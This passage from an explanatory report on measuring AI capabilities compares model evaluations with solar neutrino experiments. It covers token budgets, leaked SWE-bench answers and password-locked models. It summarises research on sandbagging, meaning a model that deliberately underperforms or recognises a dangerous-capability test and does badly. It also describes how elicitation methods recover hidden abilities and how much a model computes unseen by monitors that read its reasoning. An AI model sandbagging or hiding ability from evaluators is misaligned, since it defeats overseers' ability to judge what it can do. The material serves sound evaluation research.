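The pool scores 100 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with one answer from each model. These questions normally have four options, so 21 random guesses would include at least one right answer 99.8 per cent of the time. The perfect score is therefore almost no evidence of scientific ability.

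Fowler and colleagues do adjust the 88.8 per cent figure for another kind of luck, since a model may look like the best choice for a question only because it happened to do well in its ten attempts. They also acknowledge that real judges make mistakes and cost money. But in their abstract they describe the comparison as cost-matched, while their table lists average costs of $9.34 for the 82 per cent result and $0.17 for the best single model.

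Their result is a reasonable upper limit for a system that can call on all 21 models and check every answer, which is sometimes nearly possible in programming, but it doesn't measure any one model's undetected ability. If at least one pupil in a class solves each problem on a test, it doesn't follow that any pupil could solve them all. Sudbury's three reactions measured neutrinos from one Sun, while these answers come from 21 separate models.

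### Testing without written reasoning

Testers sometimes deliberately make a model answer without writing any reasoning first. Claude Opus 4.5 gets about 45 per cent of 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems right this way, and about 91 per cent when it can first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

The 45 per cent score understates the model's mathematical ability. But a tester may want to know how much the model can work out before it writes anything, since people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning can't see that part. Letting the model write would spoil that measurement. Sudbury's physicists likewise needed the charged-current channel, which detects only electron neutrinos, to count those neutrinos separately.

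The same choice affects time horizons, which express a model's ability as a length of human work. METR's 50 per cent horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The model itself usually takes much less time. Where written reasoning helps, a horizon measured without it will be shorter, and that shorter horizon is the relevant one for judging what a model can do unobserved. By contrast, *The Capability Frontier* adds models, attempts and a judge because it examines how much a whole system could achieve.

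Even a test that allows no written reasoning has something like a token budget. If the prompt repeats the problem five times, or adds the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, Opus 4.5's score rises from 45 to about 51 per cent. The extra text adds no information about the problem, but the model probably does some useful computation as it processes each token.

### A curve without a plateau

Testers can at least say what a model achieves with a given harness and scoring rule once its score levels off, but a score still rising when testing ends is only a lower bound, and the curve doesn't show where it will stop. AISI estimates that the leading models' 80 per cent horizon on hacking exercises is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year's models also appears faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60 per cent steeper.

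Neither horizon is the true one, because the result depends on how many tokens the model can use. METR estimates Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon, on mostly software tasks, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. More tasks would narrow that interval but would not remove the dependence on tokens.

Davis's count of argon atoms also kept growing for as long as he ran the Homestake experiment. But it grew in proportion to time, so he could divide the count by the time and get about the same rate from ten years of data as from twenty. A benchmark score divided by the number of tokens falls as the token budget grows. The gain from each doubling of the budget is steadier, at least on AISI's hacking exercises, but it depends on the mix of tasks and has to shrink as the score approaches 100 per cent.

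The equation R = s × f × N may therefore have no single N to recover until the tester fixes a budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve and comparing models at equal budgets. A tester who needs one number could read it off the curve at a stated cost, such as what a person would charge for the same work.

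## Planted abilities: testing whether elicitation finds what is known to be there

A score that is still rising when the token budget runs out doesn't show how much ability testers have missed. To measure that, researchers need a model whose ability they know in advance. They can make one by training a model to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. Evaluators without the password then try to bring the ability out, and the researchers compare the score the evaluators reach with the score the model gets when given the password.

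Planting a known ability in a model and checking whether elicitation finds it is the closest AI testing comes to calibrating a detector. Physicists did the equivalent by making a calculated amount of argon-37 in Davis's tank and by lowering a chromium source of known strength into gallium. Much of the interest in planted abilities comes from the worry that a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

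### Building a locked model

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability, even one it doesn't otherwise show, if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, a reasonable test of a model's French could tell it to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French-English dictionary in the prompt.

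They built a locked programming model in three steps:

1. They trained a capable model, Deepseek-7B-Coder, to solve programming problems as well as they could get it to.
2. They trained a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, to imitate those solutions. It made real attempts at the problems, but mostly poor ones.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the Deepseek model on both sets of answers, pairing the good ones with prompts that contained the password and the poor ones with prompts that did not.

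The password was an ordinary sentence at the beginning and end of the prompt. The researchers built similar models for mathematics, for explaining faults in programs, and for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They used separate problems for locking the models, trying to unlock them, and the final test.

### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

The main method tested was fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of correct answers, or demonstrations. In programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Recovering performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred. Each MMLU answer is one letter, which carries far less information than a page of working and is easier to memorise.

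Training on one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when the researchers had locked each branch with its own password. On MMLU, the effect varied by subject.

Fine-tuning fell short when the demonstrations were unsuitable. In the fault-finding task, the locked model stayed well below its with-password score however many reference explanations it trained on. Training it on explanations written by the strong model instead nearly closed the gap. The locked model already had the ability, but it probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

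Poor demonstrations had a similar effect. Locked models trained on answers from the weaker Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B, but often much worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A low score after such training might reflect the limits of the model that wrote the demonstrations rather than those of the model being tested. The problem gets worse as models overtake human experts, because eventually nobody will be able to write good enough demonstrations.

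### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

Testers who can recognise a right answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts according to how well they score. In the simplest version Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the locked model answered 640 problems each round, and they trained it on the best 64 answers. Up to 50 rounds of this recovered most of the planted ability in programming and fault-finding.

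It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely solved a problem. If a model solves 10 per cent of problems without the password, a round produces about 64 right answers, enough to fill the training set. If it solves 1 per cent, a round produces only about six, and wrong answers picked at random fill the other 58 places. A model that never gives a right answer has nothing to learn from, and a tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or has just never shown it.

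### How much each method recovers

Raw scores are hard to compare across models, so it helps to express each result as a share of the planted ability:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) measured this on eleven password-locked models that answered multiple-choice questions in school science. Fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 per cent. Adding random noise to the models' weights, another proposed method, recovered 0 to 3 per cent.

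They also built a model with a harder lock, on which fine-tuning recovered at most 19 per cent. With the password, that model scored within four percentage points of the original, so fine-tuning had missed an ability the model still had.

*The Elicitation Game*, a comparison of elicitation methods that Hofstätter and colleagues published in 2025, introduced a harder lock. According to Le and colleagues, both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on programming, and Hofstätter's team recommended fine-tuning.

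AISI ran a blind test with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of them locked to perform worse without a password, and a second team tried to identify the locked ones. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that fine-tuning on a single demonstration of a task always raised the locked models to at least their with-password scores on that task. One of the two was locked only on a set of hacking exercises, where the password raised its score by 13 points. The second team ran out of time during the test, so the researchers obtained that model's result on those exercises afterwards.

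| Method | Models and task | Share of the planted ability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Eleven locked models, school science (Le and colleagues) | 90–103% |
| Fine-tuning | One model with a harder lock (Le and colleagues) | 19% or less |
| Fine-tuning, one demonstration | One locked model, hacking exercises (Taylor and colleagues) | About 270% (35 points gained, 13 planted) |
| Prompting | The same model and exercises (Taylor and colleagues) | About 60% (8 of 13 points) |
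| Reinforcement learning | Programming and fault-finding (Greenblatt and colleagues) | Most |
| Random noise | Eleven locked models, school science (Le and colleagues) | 0–3% |

The 60 per cent for prompting is less impressive than it looks. The evaluators tried more than sixteen prompts, and many of them, including some unrelated to the task, raised the scores of models with nothing locked at least as much. The other locked model improved less with prompting than two of those models did.

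Prompting did much better in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), which used two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. A model scored between 50 and 58 per cent when it was shown five solved questions, or when its reply was started for it with a phrase that committed it to a correct answer. After fine-tuning, average scores were only 18 to 39 per cent. These are plain accuracies, so they can't go in the table.

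Too little training data may explain part of the conflict. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on four demonstrations in their main comparison, which used other models. If they did the same here, they used far fewer than the few hundred needed on MMLU in 2024. Their fine-tuning results also varied widely. For one model, five trials averaged 28 per cent with a standard deviation of 17 points.

Results depend on how the ability was hidden as well as on the elicitation method. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are a poor test of prompting, because they made no special effort to make the models resist it. Niyigaba and colleagues studied models whose ability was suppressed by an instruction in the prompt instead of by training. They found that five solved questions raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score by 46 points and lowered Mistral-24B's by 9.

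### Why fine-tuning needs a control

A share of 270 per cent can't all be recovery of the planted ability. The model gained 35 points, but the password added only 13, so at least 22 points came from something else. The demonstration may have taught the model something new. It may also have brought out skill that the password didn't, since the password only restores what the model did before locking.

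Suppose the child from Lisbon gets six problems right in English, and so does a classmate who speaks perfect English but has not learned the arithmetic. A teacher works through one problem with each of them, and they take another test. If the child now gets twelve right and the classmate gets nine, the coaching probably added about three, so only the other three of the child's six extra marks suggest arithmetic the child already knew. Without the classmate for comparison, all six would look like arithmetic the child already knew.

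The unlocked models in Taylor and colleagues' test served as a partial control, showing how much scores can rise when there is no lock to remove. One of them gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, after a single demonstration. An unmodified Llama model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, and gained as much when the demonstration was a programming problem. A 10-point rise is therefore weak evidence of a lock.

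Noughts and crosses was the clearest case of teaching. Most of the models, locked or not, rose to nearly 100 per cent after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the moves it had seen. The evaluators also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test, which would make even a useless demonstration look slightly helpful.

But these unlocked models are imperfect controls, because they may have had natural gaps even though nobody had planted one. If so, some of their 10 points would also be recovery. To measure teaching alone, researchers need a model that certainly lacks the ability.

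Such a model is easiest to make at a small scale. Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. The strong version of the task used 32 functions, and the weak version replaced 16 of them with functions that do nothing. A model trained only on the weak version can't have learned the missing 16. Researchers could fine-tune it on the same examples as a locked model, and the difference between their gains would be a fair estimate of how much ability the locked model recovered.

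They also ran a sort of placebo test on their larger models, fine-tuning them on more of the weak model's poor answers. Scores rose slightly in two of the four tasks, although the models had little to learn from such answers. Further training can evidently weaken a lock whatever the training data contains, but good demonstrations had a much larger effect.

### Counting what the model had to learn

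The amount of training a model needs is another clue, since it is hard to believe that one solved problem could teach a model to program. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this intuition into a quantity. They note that a hidden ability and a missing one can start from the same score and both improve with training, so accuracy alone doesn't separate them. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs along the way:

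information absorbed = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) − n × final loss on new examples

The loss on an example is the number of bits needed to specify the right answer, given the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. A model that guesses among four options needs two bits per answer. If five answers are enough to make it nearly perfect, it has absorbed at most about 10 bits. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities, which might be enough to switch on an ability the model already has but is too little to teach it a chemistry course. If the model instead needs 2,000 answers and improves slowly, it may absorb thousands of bits, and it becomes more plausible that training taught it the ability.

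No fixed number of bits separates recovering an ability from teaching one. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can rule out many possible rules at once, and that early gains may come from learning the answer format. A long demonstration also carries far more information than a single letter. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that the type of training doesn't determine which has happened either. Good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced itself, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen what it could already do.

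### Planted gaps and natural ones

These tests did not use abilities that were hard to reach for ordinary reasons, much as Davis's calibrations did not use neutrinos. A planted ability could be easier to recover than a natural one. Researchers usually add the lock at the end of training, often just after making the model as good at the task as they can. In the experiment with tiny models, models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

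A lock can also be unusually simple. Le and colleagues found a quantity in a model's internal activity that differed with and without the password. As they moved it from its locked value towards its unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 60 per cent of the way and then jumped. Setting such quantities to their unlocked values in at most five layers of a model recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the planted ability. But an evaluator without the password can't record the unlocked values, and a version of the method that didn't use the password recovered only about 28 per cent.

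A single change doesn't always close a natural gap. In the WikiProfile tests, thinking recovered only some of the facts that models had stored but could not give directly.

In other ways, a planted ability may be harder to recover. Changing two settings, without any training, nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The MMLU lock, by contrast, came from training the model to answer badly even when the prompt included a correctly solved question, the kind of help that might bring out an ordinary model's ability.

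The method of planting can also affect the result. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied hidden behaviours rather than abilities, along with tools for finding those behaviours inside a model. They took 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow secret decision rules, and planted the same rules again with a different kind of training. The new versions kept more of the original model's general ability. One of the tools also tended to get better at finding the rule where that improvement was largest.

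A method that misses a planted ability has clearly failed, because the model shows that ability when given the password. Finding a planted ability is weaker evidence that the method will work on other models. Fine-tuning recovered about 100 per cent of the ability behind one kind of lock and less than 20 per cent behind another, so a tester can't use a recovery rate from these experiments to correct an ordinary benchmark score.

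## SWE-bench Verified: a faulty scorer and leaked answers

In most of the cases so far, the scorer worked properly and an earlier step lowered the score, such as a harness that deleted a model's reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, the scorer's own tests rejected some correct answers. Some of the tasks and solutions were also in models' training data. Rejecting correct answers lowers a score and leaked solutions raise it, so a score can look reasonable when both errors are large.

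### Real faults and hidden tests

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task is based on a fault report or feature request that a programmer dealt with by changing the code. A model receives the report or request, along with the code from before that change, and writes its own change, called a patch. The scorer then runs the project's tests, which are short programs that check what the code does. Some tests failed on the old code and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. The model never sees the tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

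The programmers wrote those tests to check one particular patch, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, from August 2024, lists this among the benchmark's main weaknesses, along with vague task descriptions and software environments that could make tests fail regardless of what the model wrote. Three developers therefore reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that passed review became SWE-bench Verified.

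### The audit of February 2026

By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team rechecked any fault they found. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of the 138 had serious faults:

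| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The tests cover three faults in a function, but the description covers only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

In the first example, a patch could do everything the description requires and still fail because its function had a different name from the one used in the tests. The tests would fail on the missing name before checking what the patch does.

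The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve every time. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark. The true share may be higher, since nobody audited the other 362 tasks, but tests that reject correct patches are probably rarer among those, because o3 always solved them. The audit would also have missed most tests that accept bad patches, since these would mostly belong to tasks that models appear to solve, which the engineers did not review.

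### Signs of memorised answers

OpenAI first suspected a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them concerned Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 made up for this gap with information it had learned in training. Its written reasoning included roughly which version of Django had introduced the setting.

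OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. All three reproduced the human patch, or exact wording from the description, for some tasks. GPT-5 had the human patch and could have revealed parts of it in its prompts, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples of these cases but no count.

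Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, counted the tasks that models appeared to remember. Human experts revealed each task description to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code, and noted when it produced details they had not yet given. Every model they tested showed signs of specific memory on more than 65 per cent of the tasks and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18 per cent.

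The lower figure is the stronger evidence, because a model can sometimes guess which file needs changing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76 per cent of the time on SWE-bench, but up to 53 per cent on outside projects.

A model that remembers an answer may not have needed it. Anthropic describes a task on which its Claude Mythos Preview model worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the human-written patch and reproduced the patch's exact helper functions.

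### Scores above the supposed ceiling

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It described the 82 faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent in April 2026, well above the 83.6 per cent that would have been the maximum if all 82 were impossible. By September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.00 per cent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page the testing company no longer updates because scores are so close to the maximum. A model with that score fails only 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82.

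Newer models may have memorized the missing details, or become better at guessing them from a project's conventions. The engineers may also have been too quick to call a task impossible. Outsiders can't easily check these explanations because OpenAI released its findings without saying which tasks were faulty, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks contained errors, well below OpenAI's minimum of 16.4 per cent. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI also reports that scores rose significantly when it upgraded its harness and token limits in February 2026, so some of the earlier failures had come from the old setup rather than the tests. Its harness blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history to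 stop models from looking up the human fix, but neither measure can remove what a model learned in training.

Anthropic disputes how much memorisation matters. It had a Claude model compare every patch with the human one and estimate the probability that the patch was memorised. Mythos Preview had led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, and removing the suspicious tasks narrowed the lead by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement. However, the check is mainly for copied code and comments. It could miss a model that remembers only a function's name, which may be all that a narrow test requires, and writes the rest itself.

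Both companies could be right, since a flaw can distort every model's score without changing how the models rank. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found this on another programming benchmark. Parts of tasks failed in 80.6 per cent of runs when their tests depended on an unstated name, compared with 48.4 per cent for similar parts whose tests did not. Removing the affected tests left the ranking largely unchanged.

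### A score that is right by accident

Suppose that a model can truly solve 80 of 100 tasks. The tests wrongly reject 10 of its 80 correct patches. Of the 20 tasks it can't solve, it passes 8 by reproducing answers from its training:

| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can solve the task | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Model can't solve the task | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

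The score is 78, only two points below the truth, although the benchmark gives the wrong verdict on 18 tasks. In the equation used for detectors, the sensitivity is 70/80, or 0.875, and the memorised answers are a background of 8 counts, like the argon that cosmic rays made at Homestake:

0.875 × 80 + 8 = 78

Correcting only one of the errors makes the score worse:

| What the tester corrects | Score | Distance from the truth |
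|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78 | 2 |
| The scorer | 80 + 8 = 88 | 8 |
| The leaked answers | 70 | 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 |

A better scorer accepts the 10 correct patches that the tests rejected, but it also accepts the 8 memorised patches, which also work. Using new tasks removes the memorised patches, but if the new tests are as narrow as the old ones, they still reject an eighth of the correct patches.

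The cancellation also depends on the model. A second model with the same ability that had never seen the answers would score 70. Anyone comparing the two scores would conclude that the first model was better at programming.

### A second scorer

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used human reviewers as the scorer. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed AI-written patches that had passed the tests, and judged whether they would accept them into the real code. The maintainers would have rejected many of the patches. This standard is stricter than the benchmark's, since a maintainer may reject a patch that works but is badly written.

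METR's reviewers saw only patches that had passed, so they could find wrong passes but not wrong rejections. OpenAI's engineers concentrated on tasks that o3 often failed, so they had the opposite limitation. Filling in all four cells of the table above requires reviewing both passes and failures. Even then, a maintainer who looks only at the patch can't tell whether the model worked out the fix or memorised it, because a perfectly memorised patch is one the project has already accepted.

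Second scorers also disagree with one another. OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher put the figure at 27.4 per cent, and human engineers at 34.1 per cent. The engineers more often found tests that checked too little and so let incomplete patches pass.

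*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that classed 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks as unsolvable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) then repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, almost two thirds, though a task can need repair and still be solvable. The leading systems now solve nearly all of the repaired set. The repairs could not undo any memorisation, because the public code and its fixes are older than the models.

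### Fresh and disguised tasks

Testers can look for leaked answers by using tasks created after a model was trained, or by changing old tasks so that they look unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues did both. To change the old tasks, they reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions throughout each project, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. A Django component called `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They still used the hidden tests to determine whether a patch passed.

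GPT-5.4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 46.8 to 35.6 per cent, and the other three models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points. Renaming had the largest effect, while rewording the descriptions alone had little or none. Some of the loss may therefore reflect general familiarity with well-known projects rather than memorised answers. A programmer who has used Django for years also works faster when its parts have their usual names.

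The disguise might also have made the tasks harder for any model. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 (17.27 per cent) both with and without the disguise. This is some evidence that the disguise didn't make the tasks harder, but the sample is small. If the disguise had reduced successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15 tasks, and chance could offset a drop of four or five.

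In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) removed the tasks most likely to have leaked instead of changing them. They counted a task as leaked if the model appeared to have trained on the project and the human fix was still in the code at the end of the training period. Without these tasks, the ten best systems' scores fell by more than a fifth on problems that would take a person one to four hours. The effect shrank from 40 per cent for models from 2023 to 5 per cent for those from 2025.

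This trend doesn't fit well with OpenAI's claim that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. Part of the trend may arise because a model that solves nearly every task can't do much better on leaked tasks than on clean ones. The method would also miss a model that learned a fix from release notes or discussions after the project had removed the code.

### Agreement with expectation

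A score close to what the tester expected is evidence that a benchmark works only to the extent that a faulty benchmark would have given a different score. When one error lowers the score and another raises it, a faulty benchmark can easily land near the expected figure. A tester who expected about 80 would probably not investigate a 78, but that score could also come from a model that solves 60 tasks and has memorised the answers to 18 others, or from one that solves 88 and has 10 of its solutions rejected by bad tests.

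The expected score may not be independent either. If it comes from earlier scores on the same benchmark, or from another benchmark built from GitHub projects in the same way, the expected and measured scores can contain the same errors. Bahcall's prediction for Sudbury was a better check because he made it without the detector's data.

People also examine surprising results more closely than expected ones. Davis spent decades checking a count that was too low. If an unnoticed background had made up for the missing neutrinos, his count would have matched the prediction, and physicists would have had much less reason to look for either error. OpenAI likewise began its audit when progress stalled and chose tasks that a model kept failing. Testers can avoid this bias by auditing a random sample of passes and failures and deciding how to judge them before they know the score.

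## What the cases share and where they differ

On SWE-bench Verified, a score close to what testers expected could hide two large errors. Most of the other cases began with a reading that looked too low. In all of them, someone then tried to measure the same thing another way. In the table, as in Shapere's scheme, the source is the thing measured, the receiver is the instrument or scorer, and the path is everything in between.

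| Case | First reading | Second channel | Where the fault lay | Did the second channel settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar neutrinos | Chlorine captured a third of the predicted number | A reaction in heavy water that every flavour causes equally | Path | Yes |
| Gallium source tests | About a fifth fewer captures than expected | Neutrinos from the Sun, which gallium captures at the expected rate | Unknown | No |
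| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% | A harness that keeps the model's reasoning: 99.9% | Path, unless memory counts as part of the model | Yes, for these games |
| Factual recall | GPT-5 knew 61.8% of the facts | Counting answers with thinking as well: 84.1% | Inside the model, between storing a fact and giving it | Partly |
| Hidden knowledge | No right answer in 1,000 attempts | A probe of internal states, which still ranked the right answer first on 9% of questions | Inside the model | Partly, because the probe may add knowledge |
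| Token budgets | Scores on Humanity's Last Exam with 64,000 tokens | Up to 5 million tokens: 11.9 points more on average | Path | Only for models whose scores levelled off |
| Planted abilities | Locked models did badly without the password | The password | Source | Yes, because researchers had planted the ability |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best score of 80.9%, with slow progress | Engineers' reviews, and new or disguised tasks | Receiver (narrow tests) and source (memorised answers) | Partly |

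As with Davis's tank, repeating the first measurement on ARC-AGI-3 would not have exposed the fault. If ARC Prize had run Astra a hundred times through the Standard harness, it would have measured the same undercount more precisely. Checking the scorer would not have helped either, because it counted the moves correctly. Both the physicists and the testers needed a second way of measuring, with different weaknesses from the first.

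But the second reading proved much more in physics than in the AI cases. Sudbury's team knew how sensitive each channel was, measured the same neutrinos through all three, and had one channel that responded equally to every flavour. They also had a third reading to check the other two, and an independent prediction of the total. No AI case meets all five conditions.

### A harness has no fixed sensitivity

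Sudbury's physicists could calculate the number of neutrinos from 577 neutron captures because they knew what share of the neutrons their detector would record. That share did not depend on which flavour of neutrino had released the neutron.

Nobody can make the same conversion for a harness. Suppose a new model scores 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 through the Standard harness. For the four models with results from both harnesses, the Standard score was between 51 and 83 per cent of the Provider Adapter score. Dividing 50 by those shares gives an estimated Provider Adapter score of 60 to 98 per cent for the new model.

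Testing more models would help if each harness lowered every model's score by the same proportion. Four models and two harnesses would then give eight readings and only five unknowns: the four abilities and the ratio between the two sensitivities. Testers could solve for the unknowns and have three readings left over as a check. But all four models would then show the same share, and their shares differ. Part of the spread comes from the 100 per cent ceiling, which hides differences between the models on the Provider Adapter. If each model has its own sensitivity to each harness, there are more unknowns than readings, and every new harness or model adds more unknowns.

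Sensitivity also varies from task to task. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one ARC-AGI-3 game but left it at 0 in another. The planted abilities, the nearest thing to a calibration, have the same problem, because the share that fine-tuning recovered depended on the lock.

### Measuring the same thing twice

The Sun emitted the same neutrinos whichever reaction Sudbury used to detect them. ARC-AGI-3 is the closest match, because the same model played the same games. The other comparisons are less controlled. New programming tasks differ from the old ones in more than whether they have leaked. A reverse question about Oasis tests a different link from the one in the passage. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the second measurement is of a slightly different model.

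A model may also respond to being tested, whereas the Sun's neutrino output doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it. The worry behind the planted-ability experiments is that a model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and do badly on purpose. If a model did this, a second test would help only if the model failed to recognise it or if the test worked without the model's cooperation. Otherwise both tests would undercount for the same reason, as two chlorine detectors would, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

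### Sums and lower bounds

Each neutrino registers as only one flavour, so the counts for each flavour can be added. Sudbury's 1.76 million electron neutrinos and 3.33 million others make 5.09 million. Scores can't be added this way, because a model may solve the same task through both harnesses. If it solves 60 of 100 tasks through one and 70 through the other, the sum of 130 counts some tasks twice. The number it solves through at least one harness could be anywhere from 70, if the 70 include all of the 60, to 100, if only 30 tasks are in both sets. Testers have to compare the results task by task to find the actual number.

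No test harness has an equivalent of the neutral-current reaction, which responded equally to every type of neutrino. The best score a tester obtains, if valid, is a lower bound, because the model can do at least that much under the conditions tried. But memorised answers, lucky guesses over many attempts and a lenient scorer can push a score above what the model can do.

Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 is almost at the maximum, but for a model that scores 40 per cent on a hard benchmark, an untried harness might add two points or fifty. Physicists had a limit that didn't depend on their detectors, since the Sun's brightness fixes roughly how many neutrinos it emits, but no conservation law limits how many more problems a model might solve with better tools.

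### Predicting a score in advance

Bahcall's prediction was a number with a stated uncertainty, whereas expectations about AI models are usually vaguer. GPT-5.6 Sol's successes elsewhere gave OpenAI a good reason to look at the harness, but they didn't imply any particular score on ARC-AGI-3.

A method called ADeLe goes some way towards a numerical prediction. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports on the research, which appeared in *Nature* in April. The researchers rate each task on 18 dimensions, such as how much attention or reasoning it demands and how unusual it is. They run a model on many rated tasks to build a profile of the demands it can meet, then use the profile to predict whether the model will succeed on a task it has never attempted. An earlier version, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory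 and Predictive Power* (2025), stresses that the ratings of tasks and models don't depend on which other models the researchers test.

A profile like this could expose a faulty harness. If it implied that Sol should solve most of the early levels but Sol solved almost none, testers would have to explain a numerical shortfall. But the profile comes from the model's own scores on other tests, whereas Bahcall's prediction came from nuclear physics and the properties of the Sun. If the harness for those other tests also discarded the model's reasoning, the profile would be too low, and the low score would look normal.

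### Crossing abilities with methods

Psychologists rarely know how sensitive a test is, but they can give it to many people. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske used scores from many people to separate an ability from the method of measuring it. In their multitrait-multimethod design, researchers measure several traits in the same group of people, using several methods for each trait. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated.

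Imagine a hundred children who have moved from Lisbon to London, some of them years ago and others last month. Each takes an arithmetic test and a geography test in English, and equivalent tests in Portuguese. These invented correlations show what the results might look like:

| | Arithmetic, English | Geography, English | Arithmetic, Portuguese | Geography, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, English | 0.90 | | | |
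| Geography, English | 0.75 | 0.88 | | |
| Arithmetic, Portuguese | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.92 | |
| Geography, Portuguese | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The figures on the diagonal show how well each test agrees with a repeat of itself. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the design to workplace ergonomics, lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria for reading the figures. The diagonal should contain the highest figures, as it does here. Tests of the same trait by different methods should agree reasonably well, and better than tests that differ in both trait and method. These tests meet that standard, since the same-trait figures (0.45 and 0.40) are well above the figures for tests that differ in both (0.20 and 0.18).

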